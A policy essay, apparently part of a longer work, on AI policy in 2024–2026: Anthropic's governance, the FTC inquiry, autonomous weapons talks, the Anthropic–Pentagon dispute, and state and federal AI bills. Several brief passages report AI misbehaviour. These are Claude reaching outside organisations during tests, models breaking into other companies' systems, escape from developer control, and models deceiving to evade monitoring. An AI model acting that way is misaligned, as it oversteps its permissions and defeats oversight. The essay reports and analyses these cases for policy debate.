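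Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before its planned share sale. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect most of its directors. The company's seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Founders with that much power can refuse shareholders who want faster releases and anyone who wants slower ones.

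### Politicised scepticism

Companies can also protect profits by making people doubt that a danger exists. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. Both industries told officials and the public that the science was unsettled, so regulation should wait. ExxonMobil did this while its own scientists were confirming the science of climate change.

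Baum warned in 2020 that AI companies might copy them, for instance by funding think tanks that appear independent. He saw some features of the pattern in the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had complained of an "unchecked techno-panic" about AI, but he could not establish how close it was to industry and did not accuse it of wrongdoing. He added that companies could cast doubt on near-term harms as well as AGI, so presentists might face the same campaign as futurists.

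Industry funding is a reason to check an argument but does not make it false or insincere. ExxonMobil's doubt was dishonest because its campaign contradicted its own scientists' findings. By that standard, the best-known AI sceptics look sincere. Narayanan and Kapoor have published their reasons at length and support outside audits and disclosure rules that would cost AI companies money. Older researchers' fear of another AI winter was a professional rather than a corporate motive.

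Baum's warning has not come true in its original form, because the leading companies have mostly not denied the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tobacco executives signed nothing comparable about cigarettes while they were fighting regulation. AI companies that oppose a rule now usually accept that AI is dangerous but argue that the rule would make careful developers fall behind. Anthropic's version of this argument was "you can't do safety from second place". Industry groups also spent money on the 2026 elections, which is ordinary lobbying unless they deceived voters about the risks.

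Two episodes come closer to what Baum feared. After Claude gained access to outside organisations during tests, Anthropic told Congress that this was caused by a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later withdrew that account, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Mowshowitz says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its prospectus and plays down the danger, although Parekh counts 94 pages of risks. In both cases the company sounded more reassuring to people who could affect its income. But it corrected the first statement, and it may honestly consider the risk smaller than Mowshowitz does.

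Other critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the risks. In October 2023 Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models. Strict licensing could hurt small developers most, and warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. A presentist who sees these warnings as advertising will be reluctant to campaign alongside anyone who repeats them.

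If Anthropic's main strategy were to exaggerate the danger, it would be expected to do so to investors, who would pay for the power that danger implies, but Mowshowitz found the reverse. METR, which does not sell models, also thought that Anthropic had too little evidence for its reassuring conclusion. Anthropic seems more inclined to understate the danger than to exaggerate it, at least in formal documents. To reduce reliance on companies' judgement, Cotra proposes publishing the evidence, which would expose exaggeration as well as false reassurance.

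### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can already demand some of that evidence. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. The inquiry began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October, the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages. It sought documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy, as well as marketing materials, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026).

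A company's marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against deceptive practices. If a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for children and has reason to know otherwise, it may have deceived them. The same could be true if it tells business customers that it keeps its models under control while those models are breaking into other companies' systems. The agency does not have to decide which danger is more important or when AGI will arrive. It can also act against unfair practices, broadly those that cause consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

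The FTC had already asked seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children in September 2025. On the day it sent the new demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. The state lawsuit gives presentists another way to press their concerns about OpenAI if the FTC concentrates on hacking. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

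Consumer law is poorly suited to some futurist concerns. A model that escapes during an internal test may harm no consumer, and a fine after a catastrophe would come too late. The agency is also close to the White House. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that all AI companies must report and remedy incidents immediately. A president who wanted faster development could presumably press the agency for a gentler inquiry. Because deception requires a misleading claim or omission, a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less about safety, without making its products any safer.

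## Military uses of AI

Presentists and futurists were already campaigning together against autonomous weapons, which can attack without a person's approval, when Baum proposed the medium term as common ground. Presentists object that these weapons may mistake civilians for fighters, that nobody may be held accountable for the deaths, and that letting a machine decide who dies is an affront to human dignity. Futurists worry that countries will race to automate their armed forces, neglect safety, and come to depend on systems that act too fast for people to control. Both groups can support a rule that a person must control every attack. This is an early case of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the reasons for it.

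### If the weapons aimed better

If medium-term AI learned to tell fighters from civilians reliably, as Baum thought it might, that would answer one presentist objection but not the others.

Even the objection about mistakes might still apply if AI makes drones more accurate. Suppose an army's drones attack the wrong person in 10 per cent of strikes, and a new model cuts this to 2 per cent. At 1,000 strikes a year, the number of wrongful attacks falls from 100 to 20. But accurate drones that need no operators are cheap to use, so the army might carry out more strikes. At 10,000 strikes a year, it would attack the wrong person 200 times, twice as often as before.

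The laws of war require more than recognising a fighter. Even if recognition becomes more accurate, a commander whose target is standing in a crowded market must still judge whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Accountability could become harder to establish. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian can face a court martial. If a drone with an excellent record kills a civilian, the commander can say she had good reason to trust it, and the manufacturer can say it performed as well as promised. Someone who believes, on grounds of dignity, that no machine should decide who dies will object just as strongly when the machine picks the right person.

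For futurists, better targeting could make matters worse, because armies would have more reason to buy the weapons and their rivals more reason to match them. Some presentists, however, might change sides. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines, which feel no fear or anger, might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A presentist who cared only about the number of civilian deaths would have to support such machines if Arkin turned out to be right. The coalition is therefore more secure if it rests on accountability and human control rather than on the mistakes of current technology.

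### The campaign against killer robots

Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva the following year. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". They warned that if one major power pressed ahead with developing such weapons, an arms race was virtually inevitable, and that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. They also feared that someone would use the weapons to kill members of a particular ethnic group.

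Thousands of researchers signed the text. It did not mention superintelligence, so its signatories could include both Stuart Russell, who was worried about superintelligence, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who has long dismissed the idea that AI will take over.

The institute and the campaign later worked together. In 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Russell in which swarms of tiny drones kill politicians and students, and the campaign showed it to diplomats in Geneva.

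Most governments came to support some action on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on them in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both but against a similar resolution in 2025. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 163 supporters for one such resolution in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolutions are not binding, so the campaigners also wanted a treaty.

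### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The treaty talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so campaigners had a precedent for acting early. But all 128 member states must agree to any new rule.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. In a video message to the conference that opened on 16 November, he asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations. By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding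 instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Reuters).

Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that wanted the treaty, followed the changes to the text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes roughly this sequence:

| When | What delegates proposed to do by 2028 |
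|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate". The final wording leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any member can still veto it in 2028. The meeting's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year", as reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Eleven years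 after the open letter, the two organisations still wanted the same thing, so the lack of a treaty was not due to division between the camps.

Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention. Campaigners won treaties this way on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still protect many civilians by making the weapons disreputable and harder to buy. It would do less to address futurists' concerns, because the countries most likely to race one another would probably stay out.

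### Why armed forces might favour caution

Baum argues in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* that armed forces can be a constructive voice on safety, though many people in AI assumed the opposite. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, under which the company helped the American military analyse drone footage. But armed forces have a strong practical reason to avoid weapons that behave unpredictably, since their own soldiers are usually nearby.

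Baum's main evidence was a 2017 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence. The Department of Defense had asked the group about AGI. The group was concerned about what it called the "ilities", which include reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. In passages Baum quotes, it described these as "a potential roadblock" to the department's use of modern AI, especially in lethal systems, where someone has to be liable for the result. Presentists also demand reliability and accountability, and futurists need AI systems whose behaviour people can verify.

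However, JASON's members were outside advisers, and Baum conceded that analysts with such technical skill were not typical of the military. He also found little sign that armed forces were trying to build AGI. The projects with military links were mostly American university groups with research grants, plus a small team at Singapore's defence research agency.

Baum added the caveat that caution is much easier in peacetime. The United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s, then adopted it immediately after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Larry Schuette of the Office of Naval Research replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" when an interviewer asked him whether American opposition to autonomous weapons would last.

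### Caution in wartime

Recent wars support Baum's condition. Deen reports growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. Estimates depend on what counts as autonomous, and activists told the Associated Press that drones which choose their own targets had appeared only in select instances. Still, the trend is towards less human involvement. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies have a reason to let the drone finish the attack alone.

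A person can also be formally in control but decide very little. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to its sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the sources were right, a military at war knowingly used a system with this error rate, whereas the JASON report would lead one to expect more caution.

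War has also weakened older restraints on weapons. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy with a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not add their own limits. American law does not ban autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a departmental directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can revise that directive itself.

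### Anthropic and the Department of War

The new clause soon led to a dispute with Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a history that the two sides mostly accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see nor block what the military asked Claude to do.

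In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

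Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department and that many others had never raised such concerns. Anthropic was the careful developer whose rivals were willing to move fast. Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

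Amodei refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, one of his deputies, wrote in support of the designation that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

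Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts ruled on them.

| | San Francisco district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on sabotage of military systems | A law on risks in federal supply chains |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation? | Yes, for criticising the government | No |
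| Was the risk real? | No sound basis for expecting sabotage | Reasonable to fear that the limits could disrupt operations |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the military had installed it. The department had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the department was free to choose another supplier.

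The Washington judges gave more weight to military needs. In April they refused to suspend the designation, partly because they did not want to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. This fits Baum's condition closely, but the department had first demanded unrestricted use the previous autumn, so the conflict does not fully explain its position. In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

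Both sides were thus arguing about reliability, but Anthropic meant a model that does not kill the wrong person, while Hegseth meant one that does not refuse an order. The JASON scientists' concern remains, since the department still has each new Claude model tested before using it. However, an armed force can insist on reliability in Hegseth's sense while removing the limits that presentists and futurists want. Baum's claim therefore holds for malfunctions but is much weaker for limits on how the military uses AI.

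Anthropic's supporters had different reasons. Microsoft, which supplies software to the military, warned that an abrupt ban would disrupt contractors that had built Claude into their products. Dozens of OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, told the San Francisco court that Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons addressed real dangers, and that punishing the company would discourage others from discussing AI's risks. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, defended Anthropic's right to criticise the government. None of these arguments depends on a belief about AGI. Presentists could support the limit on surveillance, and both camps could support the limit on weapons.

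Anthropic's limits were narrower than those campaigners want. They did not protect foreigners from surveillance, and the company objected to autonomous warfare mainly because Claude was not yet good enough at it. Better targeting could remove that objection without answering the objections about accountability and dignity.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Until the court agrees, the department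 can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the second law. Neither court has ruled on whether AI should be allowed to choose whom to kill.

### The reported understanding with China

The day before the Geneva conference ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on the same subject. He had just returned from Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and told CNBC the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

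If Bessent's account is right, the leaders accepted a principle that both camps support. But an officer who approves a named target after 20 seconds is "involved" in the decision, and so is a general who switches on a thousand drones and lets them find and attack targets on their own. Unless the two governments define involvement, neither can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

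## Joint campaigns and legislation

Apart from the campaign against autonomous weapons, presentists and futurists have cooperated mostly over American laws. They began with a California bill that failed.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and started planning for a public computing cluster for researchers.

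The California State Senate's analysis lists three co-sponsors of the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the organisation that issued the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Economic Security California Action campaigns against concentrated economic power, so it had its own reason to want a public alternative to the big companies' computers. Encode Justice is a youth group founded in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software, the kind of tool ProPublica had investigated. It later took up extreme risks as well, so it held both near-term and long-term concerns before any coalition formed.

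Several large unions also supported SB 1047, including the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that more than 125 actors, directors and musicians signed a letter of support. Performers mostly feared that companies would copy their faces and voices, which the bill did not address. The National Organization for Women backed the bill for another reason. Its president, Nunes, argued in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* that the harm from unregulated AI would fall disproportionately on vulnerable people, and that companies should be legally responsible for it.

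Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Large AI companies had lobbied against the bill, as had a coalition. The coalition's letter, R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models. Newsom's explanation was closer to a presentist argument. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) praised other bills that dealt with "current, rapidly evolving risks", such as deepfakes and loss of privacy, and criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

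This was a fair description of the bill, and it reveals a weakness in the coalition. SB 1047 contained nothing on hiring software, policing or tenant screening, so people in AI ethics had little stake in defending it. Its best-known academic supporters, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, came from machine learning. The unions and women's groups had joined mainly because they distrusted large technology companies.

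### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called a "watered-down" successor to his first bill. SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care, but kept whistleblower protection and the public cluster. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

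Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, this time with the Secure AI Project, an AI safety group. They set out their case in a joint letter with other organisations (Encode, 2025). CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the SEIU and Tech Oversight California among the supporters, alongside groups that fear AI could "go rogue". The California State Assembly's July analysis also lists TechEquity Action, which campaigns on how technology affects workers and tenants and is the closest of these groups to the AI ethics community. In September Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED.

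The bill passed the Senate 37–0 in May and the Assembly 45–7 in September (California Legislature, 2025). The Senate vote overstates support for the final bill, because Wiener added the transparency rules only in July. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The bill passed with concessions, made in late amendments that the California State Assembly's September analysis describes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made companies' risk assessments of internal models confidential, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Futurists lost the most, since they care about near misses and about models still inside the company. But developers must still report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the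 deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Presentists did not get a requirement to report discrimination.

SB 53 also kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in its definition of a frontier model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below it, but a company that has trained even one larger model must still publish its safety plan.

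New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Encode campaigned for it on safety grounds. In December more than 150 parents, including some whose children had died after contact with chatbots or social media, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it without changes. The family group ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project organised their letter. The Act contains little about chatbots for children, so the parents were supporting a law aimed mainly at a different danger, as the actors had done in California.

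Hochul signed it that month after negotiating changes that removed the ban on release and brought the text close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an office to oversee developers. In both states the coalition held together until the governor signed, but the companies' objections determined much of the final text.

### The vote of 99 to 1

By then Congress had nearly stopped states from passing such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Such a federal override is called preemption. The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband funding.

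The moratorium threatened a variety of laws and bills, because campaigners who could get little from Congress had each taken a different problem to the states.

| State measure | What it does | Who had most reason to defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Protects people's voices from unauthorised copying | Musicians |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Required care to prevent discrimination by AI in jobs, housing and other important decisions | Civil rights groups and the AI ethics community |
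| Illinois's HB 3773 (2024) | Bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment | Unions and job applicants |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for children | Parents and child-safety groups |
| SB 53 and RAISE (2025) | Require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks | AI safety groups |

When the Senate voted, the two California measures were still bills and RAISE was waiting for Hochul's signature, so some groups were defending laws they hoped would be enacted. None of them had to endorse the others' laws. Musicians with no view on extinction and AI safety researchers with no view on copyright could both oppose the moratorium.

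In May, 141 organisations wrote to Congress against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. They included the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Economic Policy Institute and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, all of which work on present harms. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who wanted to protect their states' powers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *The New York Times* that ten years was far too long because AI was changing so fast.

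Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She withdrew after child-safety advocates objected that the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. This was a real victory, but there was less agreement than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted with the majority once he had lost.

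### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Donald Trump acted without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look for ways to withhold broadband money from states with laws they considered burdensome. The order criticised Colorado's law by name, on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. A president cannot repeal state laws, so Trump also asked for a federal bill that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety.

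Colorado's law against AI discrimination, the best-known state law of its kind, never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with one that mainly requires companies to give people notice, according to Tech Times. Congress had not yet overridden any state AI laws.

On 4 June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Its override of state law was much narrower than the moratorium. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but not how anyone uses them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. In exchange, the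 largest developers would have faced regular outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day.

Unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft bill within hours, although it left most of the laws they relied on in place. AI safety groups objected too, some citing concerns about present-day harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the bill's attention to loss of control, but said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Nobody knows which harms AI will cause next, so Carson's argument appeals to anyone who expects to need a new state law.

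In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which became the main AI safety bill before Congress. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size, including independent audits, risk management and incident reporting. The bill would still override state laws on frontier AI.

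Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a separate Senate bill that would require companies to design models to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state laws. The senators had not published a text or decided who would run the safety tests.

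### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft divided the company from safety groups that had been its allies on SB 53.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order blocking the model, and no other agency could suspend a model.

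Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act on two main points. First, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Second, blocking a model would be very hard. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the bill would probably make such orders harder to get than they already were, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic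 risk.

Hashim credited the draft with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought his reply addressed details but not the central faults. In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The last three go well beyond the leaked draft.

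Most of the reported criticism of the draft came from AI safety advocates. Unions and child-safety groups criticized it far less, probably because Anthropic had left state laws on child safety and civil rights alone. As the proposals became narrower, they threatened the interests of fewer groups.

| Proposal | State laws at risk | State laws left alone | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
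| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that regulate AI | Mainly general laws that treat AI like other technology | Senate removed it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that officials considered burdensome | All remained in force unless a court or state acted | In effect |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing models | Laws on using models | Sponsors revised it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier safety laws | Child safety and others | Before the House |
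| Senate talks, September 2026 | Not yet published | Not yet published | No public text |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier safety laws, and states' power to suspend models | Child safety and civil rights | Anthropic promised to revise it |

No federal override had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

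### Statements on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, the statement did not specify a number of months or mention any existing model.

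More than 100,000 people eventually signed. They included Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden; and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI. The institute's introduction gave several reasons to sign, including extinction as well as the loss of people's economic role, civil liberties and dignity.

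Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford were not among the prominent signatories the institute announced. None of them appears to have published a refusal to sign this text, but Bender had already given a reason that would apply. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who promise utopia both exaggerate what AI can do and distract attention from what companies are doing with it. Someone who considers superintelligence a marketing story would see no point in banning it, and could object that signing does harm by making the story more credible.

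The institute helped bring together a broader group for the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. Organisations that backed it included the American Federation of Teachers (a union) and the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Bannon and Rice signed again. The declaration repeats the call for a ban. It also opposes concentrated power and calls for chatbots to be tested before children use them and for AI companies to be legally responsible for harm.

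This agreement differs in kind from the 2025 statement, though neither has led to a ban. A long list gives every group its own demand, so a teachers' union can sign to protect children and accept the rest. Such a list can attract members more easily than a single measure, but signing it is weak evidence of what they would do if Congress offered them only part of it.

### The election groups of 2026

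The dispute over state laws then moved into the congressional elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to replace state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) traces its money to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) describes the industry's groups as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. On the other side, Public First, which Carson helped to found, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules and received $20 million from Anthropic. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) therefore describes the contest as partly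 a division within the industry.

Gage counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. The industry's side spent $27.9 million. The other $44.4 million came from AI safety groups and from groups Gage calls AI Populists, such as Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance. Gage lists AI ethics as a separate faction, but not among those that spent large sums. People in AI ethics thus had allies against the same companies, but no comparable fund of their own to support the candidates they chose.

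*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's groups had already changed tactics by late October because voters of both parties disliked them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed then lost, including the South Carolina candidate they had bet on most. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. All 11 candidates whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed also lost.

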